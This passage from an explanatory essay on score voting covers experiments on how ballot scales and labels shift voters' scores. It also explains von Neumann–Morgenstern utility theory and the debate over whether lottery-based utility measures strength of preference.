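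Another weakness was that the researchers used each scale in a different city and had to reweight the ballots to match the national vote. In Louvigny, each participant who had voted for Marine Le Pen, the far-right candidate, counted as 3.6 people.

Baujard, Igersheim and Lebon fixed both problems in their 2017 experiment, reported in *Some regrettable grading scale effects under different versions of evaluative voting* (2020). They handed out different ballots at random within the same polling stations and counted a blank as the lowest score on every scale. At two stations in Strasbourg, 251 voters used 0, 1, 2 and 247 used −1, 0, 1. Here are the averages for six of the eleven candidates, again with 1 added to scores on the −1, 0, 1 scale.

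| Candidate | 0, 1, 2 | −1, 0, 1 (plus 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Mélenchon | 1.22 | 1.21 |
| Hamon | 1.09 | 1.28 |
| Macron | 1.01 | 1.11 |
| Le Pen | 0.15 | 0.18 |
| Dupont-Aignan | 0.27 | 0.52 |
| Cheminade | 0.14 | 0.37 |

Jacques Cheminade, whom few voters knew much about, more than doubled his score, while Le Pen's hardly moved. A natural explanation is that voters see 0 as a lack of support and −1 as a reproach, and they don't want to reproach someone they barely know but were quite willing to reproach Le Pen. Baujard and colleagues cite a similar 1991 finding by Norbert Schwarz and others that survey respondents avoided negative numbers when rating their own success in life.

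In the first two rows, Jean-Luc Mélenchon won on one scale and Benoît Hamon on the other. The difference may be due to chance, because the groups were small and Mélenchon won on both four-step scales, with and without a negative score.

The change in the minor candidates' scores is much harder to attribute to chance, because it appeared for nearly all of them on both lengths of scale. So a score depends on what its label suggests as well as on the voter's opinion of the candidate. Voters may still have a definite strength of preference and translate it differently under different labels. In 2012 fewer than 4% of the ballots on either three-step scale contradicted the same voter's approvals, so the order at least was stable. But the labels don't stretch the scores uniformly, so rescaling them afterwards can't undo the effect. Baujard and colleagues tried raising the value of the top score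 on the −1, 0, 1 ballots to recover the ranking from the 0, 1, 2 ballots. Le Pen needed a top score worth at least 7.5 to get back above the minor candidates, and at that value the centrist Bayrou fell from second place to fourth.

### Longer scales and round numbers

Changing the length of the scale had less effect on the scores. In 2012 the researchers sorted the scores from the 0 to 20 ballots into three bands, 0 to 6, 7 to 13 and 14 to 20. The bands held 59.7%, 23.3% and 17.0% of the scores, similar to the 60.7%, 22.3% and 17.1% for scores of 0, 1 and 2 on the three-score ballots.

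However, voters didn't use the longer scale as finely as it allowed. About two thirds of their scores were 0, 5, 10, 15 or 20. A score of 10, often the pass mark in French schools, made up 9.9% of the total, while 9 and 11 made up about 2% each. We therefore can't safely assume that a voter who gave a 10 had ruled out 9 and 11. Contradictions with the approval ballot were also more common on this scale, at 8.9%, although a longer scale gives voters more opportunities to contradict themselves.

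In 2017, at two polling stations in Hérouville-Saint-Clair in Normandy, 350 voters scored the candidates from 0 to 3 and 311 scored them from 0 to 5. When each score was divided by the maximum of its scale, the averages differed significantly for only two candidates, both little known. But 84% of voters used the whole of the 0-to-3 scale, compared with 65% for the 0-to-5 scale. Most of the rest gave no candidate the top score.

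Baujard and colleagues regard this as a defect, because a voter whose scores run from 0 to 4 has less influence than one whose scores run from 0 to 5. But unlike the effect of the negative label, it is compatible with a fixed inner number. If a voter places a favourite 85% of the way from the lowest possible score to the highest, that is 2.55 on the shorter scale, which rounds to the top score of 3, and 4.25 on the longer one, which rounds to 4. If about a fifth of voters placed their favourites between 83% and 90% of the way up, rounding alone would account for the difference.

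Besides rounding, voters have to decide where the ends of the scale are. Baujard and colleagues call this the calibration problem and describe two sincere ways to solve it. A voter can give the worst candidate on the ballot the minimum and the best the maximum, then place the others in proportion. Or the voter can imagine an absolutely good candidate and an absolutely bad one, and measure the real candidates against those. Someone who finds the whole field mediocre might score three candidates 0, 3 and 5 by the first method and 1, 2.2 and 3 by the second. The ratio between the gaps is the same, but the second ballot has two fifths of the influence of the first. The voters who gave no candidate the top score were evidently not using the first method.

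### Adding candidates to the list

If voters score candidates against one another, they should lower their favourite's score when a candidate they like more enters the race. The existing scores should stay the same if voters instead use an independent standard, as Hillinger supposed in replying to Arrow.

*Comparing Voting Methods* (Igersheim, Durand and colleagues, 2022) reports an online survey of 2,347 American adults between 3 and 8 November 2016, just before the presidential election. A random 1,159 of them saw Hillary Clinton, Donald Trump, Gary Johnson and Jill Stein, while the other 1,188 saw these four and five more, including Bernie Sanders and Ted Cruz. Respondents scored each candidate from 0 ("Worse") to 5 ("Better") as if voting. In a separate question, they rated how much they honestly wanted each one elected, from 0 ("Do not want this person elected") to 5 ("Very much want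 this person to be elected").

| Candidate | Vote, 4 names | Vote, 9 names | Honest wish, 4 names | Honest wish, 9 names |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clinton | 2.33 | 2.32 | 2.20 | 2.11 |
| Trump | 1.89 | 2.00 | 1.75 | 1.77 |
| Johnson | 1.59 | 1.50 | 1.30 | 1.07 |
| Stein | 1.30 | 1.21 | 1.03 | 0.78 |

The voting scores barely shifted, and with standard errors of 0.05 to 0.07 on each average, all of the changes could be due to chance. Approval was less stable, and Clinton's fell from 50% to 40% when the list of candidates grew. Igersheim and colleagues take the steady scores as evidence that voters judge candidates in a fairly absolute way.

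That reading is reasonable, but the test is fairly weak. Adding candidates changes the ends of a voter's scale only if the voter considers one of them better than the old favourite or worse than the old bottom choice. About 20% of the second group named Sanders as their single choice. If all of them had scored Clinton one point lower as a result, her average would have dropped by only 0.2, about two standard errors of the difference. Voters who found a new worst candidate on the longer list would have raised her average.

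On the question about honest wishes, Johnson fell by 0.23 and Stein by 0.25, each more than three standard errors. Many respondents probably knew little about them, since a Gallup poll that year found that two thirds of Americans didn't know who the two were. Opinions that vague may well depend on which other candidates are listed.

The same people answered the two questions differently, although both used the same numbers. With nine names, 40% of the voting scores were 0, compared with 55% of the scores for honest wishes. Igersheim and colleagues see traces of strategic exaggeration in the voting scores, but the labels may also matter. Darrell Castle of the Constitution Party, who had no chance of winning, averaged 0.95 on the voting question and 0.63 on the question about honest wishes. Someone who wants neither Castle nor Trump, but objects more to Trump, can sincerely give both a 0 when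 it means "do not want this person elected", but has a reason to give Castle a 1 when 0 only means "worse".

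## How choices between lotteries yield utility numbers

Experiments on labels and scales can't answer Arrow's objection, because voters may have definite utility gaps between candidates and still report them badly. Arrow thought choices reveal only the order of a person's preferences. If someone chooses tea over coffee and coffee over milk, utilities of 3, 2 and 1 fit those choices. As the textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* points out, 100, 0 and −8 fit them equally well.

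The textbook traces the reply to Frank Ramsey, who noticed in 1926 that choices under uncertainty reveal more than the order of a person's preferences. Von Neumann rediscovered the idea and published a simpler version with Morgenstern in *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior* (1944). Suppose we offer the tea drinker a choice between a sure cup of coffee and a gamble that yields either tea or milk. If the utilities of tea, coffee and milk are 3, 2 and 1, the gamble becomes worth taking once the chance of tea reaches 50%. If they are 100, 0 and −8, a chance of about 7% is enough. Both sets of utilities rank the drinks in the same order, but they imply different choices about the gamble, so one of them must be wrong.

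### The four axioms

A lottery yields each of several outcomes with a stated probability. In an election the outcomes are candidates taking office, and a certain win for one candidate counts as a lottery that gives that candidate probability 1. Let L, M and N be lotteries. L ≻ M means the voter prefers L to M, L ∼ M means the voter is indifferent between them, and L ≽ M means one or the other. The expression pL + (1 − p)N is the lottery that gives L with probability p and N otherwise. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem needs four assumptions about one person's preferences.

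The first is completeness, which requires that for any L and M, either L ≻ M, or M ≻ L, or L ∼ M. A voter who can rank A, B and C must also be able to compare B for certain with a 63% chance of A and a 37% chance of C. Someone torn between A's economic policy and B's foreign policy may not satisfy this. Being torn is different from being indifferent. If A adopts one more small policy that the voter likes, an indifferent voter will now prefer A, while a torn voter may stay torn. Von Neumann and Morgenstern admitted that it might be more realistic to allow for such people. In a 2007 post to a mailing list on election methods, Jobst explained that torn voters can still have utilities of a kind if each candidate gets a list of numbers. One candidate is then at least as good as another only if every number on the list is at least as high. A score ballot can't record such a list because it has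 room for only one number per candidate.

Transitivity requires that if L ≽ M and M ≽ N, then L ≽ N. For example, a voter who prefers A to B, and prefers B to an even chance of A or C, must prefer A to that even chance. In the earlier majority cycle, the preferences of the three voters, with the orders ABC, BCA and CAB, are all transitive, but the majority's preferences are not. The theorem can therefore supply utilities for each voter but not for the majority.

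According to the continuity axiom, if L ≻ M ≻ N, there is some probability p, strictly between 0 and 1, for which M ∼ pL + (1 − p)N. Suppose a voter prefers A to B and B to C, and we offer them a choice between B and a lottery over A and C. If the lottery is nearly certain to yield A, the voter presumably takes the lottery, and if it is nearly certain to yield C, the voter takes B. Somewhere in between, there should be a probability of A at which the voter is indifferent.

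Fishburn (1988), in *Nonlinear Preference and Utility Theory*, regards continuity as more a reasonable concession to the real number system than a principle of rationality. A voter who expects C to start a nuclear war might prefer A to B but refuse every lottery that includes C, however small the chance, so there is no tipping point. Jobst shows that such a voter still has utilities if we allow infinitesimals, which are greater than zero but smaller than any ordinary positive number. We could put C at 0, B at 1 and A at 1 plus an infinitesimal. No ballot has steps that small, so an accurate ballot would give A and B the same score.

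The last axiom, independence, requires that for any third lottery N and any p above 0, L ≽ M exactly when pL + (1 − p)N ≽ pM + (1 − p)N. Suppose there is a 30% chance that a court annuls the election and leaves C in office as a caretaker. A voter who prefers A to B should also prefer a 70% chance of A to a 70% chance of B, with C otherwise in both cases. Fishburn gives the usual defence, which treats each lottery as having two stages. The first stage decides whether C stays on, and the chance of that is the same in both lotteries. The choice between A and B matters only if C doesn't stay, and in that case the voter prefers A.

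The independence axiom here is about what happens to one person's preference between two options when both include the same chance of something else. Despite the name, it has little to do with Arrow's independence of irrelevant alternatives, which limits what a group's ranking of two candidates may depend on.

Von Neumann and Morgenstern never stated the independence axiom explicitly. Fishburn and Wakker (1995) report that its absence caused great confusion until Edmond Malinvaud cleared it up in 1952. Without telling readers, von Neumann and Morgenstern had treated all prospects a person is indifferent between as a single object. This let them swap one such prospect for another inside any lottery, which is much of what independence permits.

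The proof also assumes that only the final chances matter. Suppose a coin toss decides between A for certain and a second lottery with a 40% chance of A and a 60% chance of C. Overall, A has a 70% chance and C a 30% chance, so the voter must treat the two-stage lottery as equivalent to a single draw with those chances. A voter who enjoys suspense might not do so. Von Neumann and Morgenstern thought their system had no consistent way to express a special pleasure in gambling.

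### From three answers to a scale

People do break these axioms, especially independence. For a voter who satisfies them, the theorem guarantees a function u that gives each candidate a number and whose expected value ranks all lotteries as the voter does. If a lottery gives candidates x₁, …, xₘ the probabilities p₁, …, pₘ, its expected utility is p₁u(x₁) + … + pₘu(xₘ). The voter prefers one lottery to another exactly when the first has higher expected utility, and is indifferent exactly when the two are equal.

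Bonanno (2015) shows how to find the numbers for m outcomes with at most m − 1 questions, which is at most three for four candidates. We first ask our voter to rank the candidates, and the voter answers A > B > D > C. We give the best candidate 1 and the worst 0, so u(A) = 1 and u(C) = 0.

The second question is what chance of A, with C otherwise, would be as good as B for certain. The voter says 70%. That lottery has an expected utility of 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 0 = 0.7, so u(B) must be 0.7. The third question is the same, with D in place of B. The voter says 40%, so u(D) = 0.4.

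We can now predict choices that the voter has never considered. Take these two lotteries:

| | A | B | D | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First lottery | 0% | 50% | 30% | 20% |
| Second lottery | 25% | 0% | 50% | 25% |

The proof of the theorem converts every lottery into an equivalent one between the best and worst outcomes, A and C. In the first lottery, we replace B with a 70% chance of A and a 30% chance of C, and D with a 40% chance of A and a 60% chance of C. The voter is indifferent between each outcome and its replacement, so by independence the voter is also indifferent between the original lottery and the new one. The new lottery contains only A and C, and the chance of A is 0.5 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.47. In the second lottery, the same method gives a chance of A of 0.25 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.45. The voter should therefore choose the first lottery, because it is equivalent to a slightly better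 chance of A.

Bonanno lists as a separate axiom that a voter prefers a higher chance of the best outcome, but this follows from independence. If one lottery gives a 47% chance of A and another gives a 45% chance, with C otherwise, they differ in only 2% of cases. In those cases the first gives A and the second gives C, and the voter prefers A.

A lottery's expected utility is thus the chance of A in the equivalent lottery between A and C. We don't have to assume that voters do any multiplication or have numbers in their heads.

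The method can fail even though we chose u(B) and u(D) to fit the voter's answers, because those answers also commit the voter to others. For example, an even chance of A or D has an expected utility of (1 + 0.4)/2 = 0.7, the same as B. We can check this without using utility by replacing D with a 40% chance of A and a 60% chance of C. The even chance of A or D then becomes a 70% chance of A and a 30% chance of C, which the voter has already called exactly as good as B. If the voter now prefers B to an even chance of A or D, either the answers were imprecise or the voter has broken one of the assumptions.

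We can sometimes use the theorem to predict a choice even when we don't know the utilities, as another of Bonanno's examples shows. Suppose we know only that someone prefers a 25% chance of B to a 20% chance of A, with C otherwise in both cases. Then 0.25u(B) + 0.75u(C) is greater than 0.2u(A) + 0.8u(C), which simplifies to u(B) > 0.8u(A) + 0.2u(C). This person must therefore prefer B for certain to an 80% chance of A with C otherwise. Our voter has the opposite preference in both cases (expected utilities of 0.2 against 0.175, and 0.8 against 0.7), which is equally consistent with the theorem.

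### What survives a change of scale

We chose 0 and 1 for convenience. If we replace each utility u with a·u + b, where a is positive, a lottery with expected utility E has expected utility a·E + b, because its probabilities add up to 1. The lotteries stay in the same order, so the new numbers represent the voter's preferences as well as the old ones did.

No other change is possible. Suppose that v is any function whose expected value ranks all lotteries as the voter does. The voter is indifferent between B and a 70% chance of A with C otherwise, so v(B) must equal 0.7v(A) + 0.3v(C). We can rewrite this as 0.7[v(A) − v(C)] + v(C). The same reasoning applies to every candidate x:

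v(x) = u(x)·[v(A) − v(C)] + v(C).

This has the form a·u(x) + b, where a is v(A) − v(C) and b is v(C). The voter prefers A to C, so a is positive. The numbers are therefore unique up to a positive affine transformation, which means they form an interval scale.

Here are the voter's utilities after an allowed change and after a forbidden one.

| | u | 20u − 5 | u² |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 15 | 1 |
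| B | 0.7 | 9 | 0.49 |
| D | 0.4 | 3 | 0.16 |
| C | 0 | −5 | 0 |

In the first column, the gap between D and C is 0.4 and the gap between A and B is 0.3. In the second column, these gaps are 8 and 6. In both columns, the gap between D and C is four thirds of the gap between A and B. A transformation always preserves the ratio of two gaps, because b cancels when we subtract to find each gap, and a multiplies every gap, so it cancels when we divide one by another.

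Rescaling changes the levels of the utilities. B's utility is 1.75 times D's in the first column and 3 times D's in the second, so it is meaningless to call B "1.75 times as good" as D. The sign is arbitrary too. If we subtract 0.5 from every number in the first column, D falls to −0.1, although the voter's opinion of D hasn't changed. Lottery choices between these four candidates therefore can't show whether D is good or bad in any absolute sense. French voters who saw −1 as a reproach were giving zero a meaning that it doesn't have in vNM utility.

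Squaring the scores keeps the candidates in the same order but is inconsistent with the voter's lottery choices. With the numbers in the last column, a 70% chance of A with C otherwise would be worth 0.7 and B only 0.49, so the voter should prefer the lottery, but the voter is indifferent. We can use lottery choices, but not rankings, to determine whether the original or the squared scores in the three-voter election were right.

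It doesn't matter which two candidates we use to fix the scale. *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* explains how to measure outcomes that lie outside the two starting points. Suppose we had set D at 0 and B at 1. The voter is indifferent between B and an even chance of A or D, so half of A's utility must equal 1, and A gets 2. The voter is also indifferent between D and a lottery with a 4/7 chance of B and a 3/7 chance of C, which puts C at −4/3. The new numbers for A, B, D and C are 2, 1, 0 and −4/3. They differ from the old ones, but the gap between D and C is still four thirds of the gap between A and B.

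The same method can give a number to a new candidate. Suppose E enters the race, and the voter is indifferent between A for certain and a lottery with an 80% chance of E and a 20% chance of C. Then 0.8u(E) = 1, so E gets 1.25 and nobody else's number has to change. If the ballot stops at 1, we can divide every number by 1.25, which gives E 1, A 0.8, B 0.56, D 0.32 and C 0. This doesn't change the ratios of the gaps between the old candidates.

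### Comparing two gaps with a coin

To learn which of two gaps is larger, we don't need to measure either of them. For any candidates w, x, y and z, these three statements are equivalent:

- u(w) − u(x) > u(y) − u(z)
- u(w) + u(z) > u(x) + u(y)
- ½u(w) + ½u(z) > ½u(x) + ½u(y)

The utility gap between w and x is larger than the gap between y and z exactly when the voter prefers an even chance of w or z to an even chance of x or y, because a voter chooses the lottery with the higher expected utility.

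We can use the rule to check whether the gap between D and C is larger for our voter than the gap between A and B. An even chance of D or B is worth (0.4 + 0.7)/2 = 0.55, and an even chance of C or A is worth 0.5. The voter prefers the first lottery, so the gap between D and C is larger.

The reason is easier to see with a coin toss that gives C on heads and B on tails. The voter may improve one side, by replacing either C with D or B with A. Each improvement would take effect half the time, so a voter who chooses the first must gain more from having D instead of C than from having A instead of B.

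With three candidates, the rule is simpler. The gap between A and B is larger than the gap between B and C if the voter prefers an even chance of A or C to B for certain. Von Neumann and Morgenstern illustrated this case with drinks. Someone who prefers tea to coffee and coffee to milk can show which gap is larger by choosing between a cup of coffee and a glass of tea or milk, decided by a coin toss.

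Even-chance lotteries may not be enough to determine the numbers, though. Suppose our voter compares only single candidates and even chances of two of the four candidates. B is as good as an even chance of A or D, so u(B) is halfway between u(D) and 1. The voter prefers an even chance of A or C to D, so u(D) is below 1/2, and prefers an even chance of B or D to an even chance of A or C, so u(D) is above 1/3. So u(D) can be anywhere between 1/3 and 1/2, and u(B) between 2/3 and 3/4, and no other question of this kind narrows the ranges. Fishburn notes that with finitely many outcomes, comparisons of gaps may not determine the utilities up to a positive affine transformation unless the outcomes are evenly spaced or belong to some richer structure. The theorem avoids this problem by assuming preferences over lotteries with every possible probability, including 70% and 40%.

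### What von Neumann and Morgenstern claimed

Von Neumann and Morgenstern expected economists to object that they had assumed their conclusion. On this objection, a person's choice between coffee and a coin toss can show that one gap in preference is larger than another only if we already assume that gaps have sizes. They called this a complete misunderstanding, because they had assumed only that people can compare imagined events, including combinations of events with stated probabilities. People didn't need an intuition about the relative sizes of two preferences. Von Neumann and Morgenstern thought this was an advantage because simple questioning can reveal which of two events a person prefers.

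Von Neumann and Morgenstern compared combining events to finding a centre of gravity. Adding two positions in space makes no sense, but weights placed at them have a centre of gravity somewhere in between. Likewise, tea and milk have no meaningful sum, but a lottery between them may be exactly as good as coffee. Utilities are numbers assigned so that a lottery's utility is the average of its outcomes' utilities, weighted by their probabilities. The two wrote that they had "practically defined numerical utility" as the thing for which it is legitimate to calculate expected values.

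Fishburn stresses that the vNM axioms involve only ordinary comparisons of one lottery with another, with no notion of strength of preference, and quotes the economist William Baumol's description of the result as "the cardinal utility which is ordinal". Bonanno likewise calls a utility function only a tool for representing a ranking. The theorem doesn't establish whether a gap in vNM utility also measures strength of preference.

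Von Neumann and Morgenstern had greater ambitions for the method. They pointed out that the theory of heat had also begun with only the sense that one body is warmer than another, and that nobody could have foreseen it would lead to a rigid scale of temperature. They warned economists against declaring too confidently that utility can never be numerical. In a footnote, they added that they had found no basis for comparing the utilities of different people.

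Their result answers Arrow's complaint that one person's choices reveal only an order. Arrow also argued that even numbers derived from gambles would be irrelevant to the good of a group, and the theorem doesn't address that argument. But once we have chosen the ends of the scale, a voter's 0.7 for B isn't arbitrary, because it corresponds to the voter's indifference between B and one particular lottery, and that indifference doesn't depend on our choice of numbers.

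### Telling a voter what to write

Bonanno remarks that it would make no sense to ask people what their von Neumann-Morgenstern utility function is. They may know exactly what they prefer without ever having heard of utility. A score ballot without instructions comes close to asking voters for their utility function. Some election reformers therefore suggest questions about lotteries, which voters can answer without knowing the theory.

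First the voter needs the ends of the scale. The reference entry *range voting* (2013) describes a ballot from 0 to 99 and advises giving the best candidate 99 and the worst 0. Those correspond to the 1 and the 0 in the construction above. For everyone in between, the voter can use the rule from Smith's answer to Lundell, so a tipping point of 70% becomes a score 70% of the way up the scale. Our voter's ballots would look like this, with scores rounded to the nearest whole number:

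| Scale | A | B | D | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 10 | 10 | 7 | 4 | 0 |
| 0 to 20 | 20 | 14 | 8 | 0 |
| 0 to 99 | 99 | 69 | 40 | 0 |
| −1, 0, 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | −1 |

The shortest scale hides the difference between B and D. On the scale from 0 to 20, D gets an 8, which would be below the pass mark in a French school. Here it only means that D is as good as a lottery with a 40% chance of A and a 60% chance of C. A voter who has nothing against D might still hesitate to give it an 8.

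Few people could say offhand that their tipping point is 70% and not 65%, but a ballot from 0 to 10 doesn't require that much precision. Our voter prefers B to an even chance of A or C, so B's score is above 5. The voter takes the lottery when the chance of A is 75%, but prefers B when it is 65%. The tipping point is therefore between 65% and 75%, which rounds to a score of 7. Forest Simmons suggested a method that needs only a coin. If a voter doesn't care whether X wins or a coin toss decides between Y and Z, then X's score belongs halfway between the scores of Y and Z.

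The questions are only about who ends up in office, so a voter who would consider A illegitimate after a lottery has to ignore that when answering. Otherwise "A" would mean something different in the lottery from what it means on the ballot. Real voters face similar choices, since any vote cast before the result is known amounts to choosing between lotteries. The earlier calculation of whether an extra point for B is worth giving, 6q − 4p, multiplied utilities by chances. The theorem justifies this, but the 10, 6 and 0 in that example have to be vNM utilities.

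Lottery questions can also test the scores of the first two voters in the three-voter election, who gave A 10, B 6 and C 0. Their 6 is accurate if they are indifferent between B and a 60% chance of A with C otherwise. If they are instead indifferent at a 30% chance, they should have given B a 3, which would have changed the winner.

Lottery questions don't determine where a voter should put the ends of the scale, though. Someone who dislikes the whole field can just as well answer them using an imaginary ideal president and an imaginary terrible one as the ends. The real candidates' scores would then be closer together but still consistent with the same lottery choices.

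## Whether a utility difference is a strength of preference

The coin-toss test for comparing two gaps can disagree with how the voter feels about them. Suppose a voter feels that going from C to B is exactly as big an improvement as going from B to A but, being cautious, prefers B for certain to an even chance of A or C. The vNM utility gap between B and C is then larger than the gap between A and B.

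Supporters of cardinal ballots who say that vNM utility shows how strongly a voter prefers one candidate to another rely on an argument like this:

1. A voter's choices between lotteries fix the ratio of any two differences in vNM utility.
2. In weighing a lottery, a voter weighs how much better one outcome is than another.
3. So differences in vNM utility measure strength of preference.

The theorem proves premise 1 for any voter who satisfies the four axioms. It doesn't prove premise 2, since the axioms concern only preferences between lotteries. *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* sets out a similar argument for the claim that rational people maximise expected utility. That argument also needs a separate premise, that the function the theorem supplies is the person's "true utility function". According to the textbook, it is natural to judge the strength of a motive by what someone is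 prepared to do. If a sense of duty gets you out of bed, you can hardly say that your wish to stay there was stronger. But this test shows only which motive was stronger, and a cardinal scale has to show by how much.

In a loose sense premise 2 is surely true, because anyone who thinks about a risk considers how much there is to gain and lose. The conclusion requires something stricter. Let v be riskless value, meaning how strongly the voter prefers an outcome apart from any attitude to risk. A lottery that gives A with probability p and C otherwise offers a chance p of gaining v(A) − v(B), compared with having B for certain, and a chance 1 − p of losing v(B) − v(C). Premise 2 has to mean that the voter is indifferent exactly when

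p·[v(A) − v(B)] = (1 − p)·[v(B) − v(C)].

On this reading, the voter multiplies each gap by its probability and considers nothing else. A voter who gives losses extra weight still "weighs how much better one outcome is than another", but the equation does not hold for that voter.

### Two voters with the same lottery choices

Suppose one voter is risk-averse, with vNM utility equal to the square root of riskless value, and another is risk-neutral, with vNM utility equal to riskless value.

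| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious voter: riskless value | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Cautious voter: vNM utility | 1 | 0.71 | 0 |
| Neutral voter: riskless value | 1 | 0.71 | 0 |
| Neutral voter: vNM utility | 1 | 0.71 | 0 |

Both voters are indifferent between B for certain and a gamble with a 71% chance of A and a 29% chance of C. For the neutral voter, the gamble offers a 71% chance of gaining 0.29 and a 29% chance of losing 0.71, so the expected gain and loss balance. The cautious voter would gain or lose the same amount, 0.5, but still needs odds of 71 to 29 to give up B. This voter in effect treats a loss as about 2.4 times as serious as an equal gain.

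Asking about more lotteries won't help us tell the two voters apart. Any lottery that gives A a chance p and B a chance q has an expected utility of p + 0.71q for both, so they rank every lottery over these three candidates the same way. Both also satisfy all four axioms. A third voter might give B a riskless value of 0.9 but be more willing to take risks, with utility equal to value raised to the power 3.3, which also makes B's utility 0.71. For any riskless value of B between 0 and 1, some attitude to risk would produce the same choices.

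This could change the result of the three-voter election. Suppose the two voters who rank A first and C last are both like the cautious voter. If they score by their lottery choices, each gives B a 7, and B beats A by 24 to 20. If they score by riskless value instead, each gives B a 5, and A and B tie at 20.

### The objection in the 1950s

Arrow used almost the same example in the 1951 book that contains his impossibility theorem. He pointed out that we could replace a person's vNM utilities with their squares and say that the person maximises the expected value of the square root. Squaring 1, 0.71 and 0 gives 1, 0.5 and 0, so Arrow's change turns the neutral voter's numbers into the cautious voter's. He accepted that the original numbers were more convenient for describing how people choose under risk, but he denied that this gave them any ethical significance. Otherwise, he thought, people's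 taste for gambling would help determine how society distributes its income.

Daniel Ellsberg also argued, in 1954, that von Neumann and Morgenstern had attached the old word "utility" to a new kind of measurement, and that the new measure need not agree with the old one. Baumol held that the new numbers were for predicting choices between gambles. He described a gain in vNM utility as a rate of exchange, the extra chance of winning a standard prize that a person would accept in place of that gain. For both of our voters, having B instead of C is worth a 71-percentage-point increase in the chance of A, however strongly either of them feels about the candidates.

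Duncan Luce and Howard Raiffa list the inference among common fallacies in their 1957 textbook *Games and Decisions*. Suppose a person prefers A to B, B to C and C to D, and the utility gap between A and B is larger than the gap between C and D. It does not follow that the person prefers the change from B to A over the change from D to C. The utilities come from comparisons between pairs of alternatives, some of them lotteries, and nobody has asked the person to compare one change with another.

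This became the standard view. Abdellaoui, Barrios and Wakker (2005), in *Reconciling Introspective Utility with Revealed Preference*, summarise it as holding that vNM utility is cardinal in the mathematical sense but isn't the index of goodness that nineteenth-century economists had in mind. Fishburn reports that the confusion took about ten years to clear up, and that several writers wished von Neumann and Morgenstern had chosen a word other than "utility".

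The critics agreed that the inference fails, but they gave incompatible reasons. Some said that people have riskless values and that vNM utility mixes these with caution. Others, including Arrow, said that people have no riskless values to measure. According to *Expected utility* (2002), Arrow called cardinal utility under certainty "a meaningless concept", and the statistician Leonard Savage warned against confusing vNM utility with the "now almost obsolete notion of utility in riskless situations". If they were right, the rows for riskless value in the table above mean nothing, so the table doesn't describe two different voters. An opponent of lottery-based scores can therefore argue that 7 overstates the cautious voter's preference for B over C, or that there is no strength of preference to overstate, but can't consistently argue both.

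Von Neumann and Morgenstern also used their utilities for more than gambles. Peter Wakker observed that in their theory of games, the function that represents preferences over lotteries also measures the payments players make to one another. He considered this use as open to dispute as using the function to measure welfare.

VNM utility is still the right quantity for some purposes. A vote is a gamble while the result is unknown, so the cautious voter should use B's vNM utility, 0.71, when deciding whether to give B another point. If that point is equally likely to change the winner from A to B or from C to B, it adds nothing to the expected riskless value but raises the expected vNM utility, and the voter would choose to give it. *VNM expected utility theory*, a post on the forum LessWrong, similarly argues that vNM utility describes people's decisions and not their well-being, and that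 adding it up across a group is a way to share power.

### Measuring value without lotteries

The idea of riskless value is much older than the theorem. In 1738 the Swiss mathematician Daniel Bernoulli proposed that each further sum of money is worth less to a person than the one before, and that the value of wealth grows with its logarithm. He thought people should judge a gamble by the expected value of that logarithm. One of Fishburn's examples is a wager with an even chance of winning $21,000 or losing $20,000, which gains $500 on average. For someone who has $100,000, Bernoulli's formula makes the wager only as good as having about $98,400 for certain, so this person should refuse.

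Bernoulli explained the refusal entirely by the diminishing value of each extra dollar. But someone who valued every dollar equally might still refuse, out of caution. Bernoulli's second proposal rules this out, since it is premise 2 applied to money. Alfred Marshall also relied on it in 1890, when he treated diminishing utility and aversion to risk as equivalent.

In the 1920s and 1930s, Ragnar Frisch, Oskar Lange and Franz Alt worked out conditions under which we could measure riskless value by itself. In their method, people compare strengths of preference directly. In Fishburn's illustration, we look for the sum x such that you prefer $100 to x exactly as strongly as you prefer x to nothing. If your answer is $40, $40 lies halfway in value between $0 and $100. Similar questions fill in the rest of the scale. The halfway point in vNM utility is the sum you find exactly as good as a coin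 toss for $100 or nothing, and it could be less than $40.

James Dyer and Rakesh Sarin, who worked on methods for helping people make decisions, made this distinction precise in articles published in 1979 and 1982. They kept the word "utility" for the function u that represents choices between lotteries. A measurable value function v represents comparisons between exchanges. It has the property that

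v(w) − v(x) > v(y) − v(z)

exactly when the person prefers having w instead of x more strongly than having y instead of z. Under suitable conditions on these comparisons, v is also unique up to a positive affine transformation. Both functions are therefore interval scales, and both rank the outcomes in the same order, but their gaps may differ. The relation between them, u = f(v), shows the person's attitude to risk in value. Dyer and Sarin called this relative risk aversion if f rises ever more slowly, as a square root does.

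Their distinction separates the falling value of each extra dollar from caution about risk, which economists usually put under one name. Suppose the value of money to someone is the square root of the sum, and that person's utility is the square root of value. Consider an even chance of $100 or nothing, which pays $50 on average. If only the falling value of money mattered, the gamble would be as good as $25, because the value of $25 is 5, halfway between 0 and 10. The person's caution about risks to value lowers this to $6.25. An economist who saw only the final figure would call the whole $43.75 difference between it and the average risk aversion. Fishburn notes that some writers would use the term only for the drop from $25 to $6.25. Lottery choices alone don't show how to divide the difference, since someone who was neutral to risk in value, but for whom money lost its value faster, would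 also settle for $6.25.

Dyer and Sarin assume that people can compare exchanges without imagining a lottery. It is easy to say which of two changes of government you would welcome more, but harder to say that you would welcome both exactly equally. With only a few candidates, such comparisons may also fail to determine the numbers, as even-chance lotteries did. Abdellaoui and colleagues report that most economists regard these comparisons as meaningless because they rest on introspection rather than choices.

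But we can build a riskless scale from choices if each outcome has more than one part. Suppose the city may restore a park near the cautious voter's home, whoever wins the election. The voter is indifferent between A with the park shabby and B with it restored, and also between B with the park shabby and C with it restored. If restoring the park is worth the same to the voter whoever holds office, the steps from B to A and from C to B are each worth one restoration. B is therefore halfway between C and A, and we found this without a lottery. Fishburn describes conditions under which additive scales of this kind are unique up to a positive affine transformation.

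With the park in the picture, lotteries can even separate our two voters. Consider these coin tosses:

| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| First coin toss | A, restored park | C, shabby park |
| Second coin toss | A, shabby park | C, restored park |

Each coin toss gives an even chance of A or C and an even chance of a restored park. If the park adds the same amount to the neutral voter's utility whoever wins, that voter is indifferent between the two. For the cautious voter, the restored park has a riskless value of 0.5, so the possible totals are 1.5 or 0 in the first coin toss and 1 or 0.5 in the second. The average square roots are 0.61 and 0.85, so the cautious voter chooses the second.

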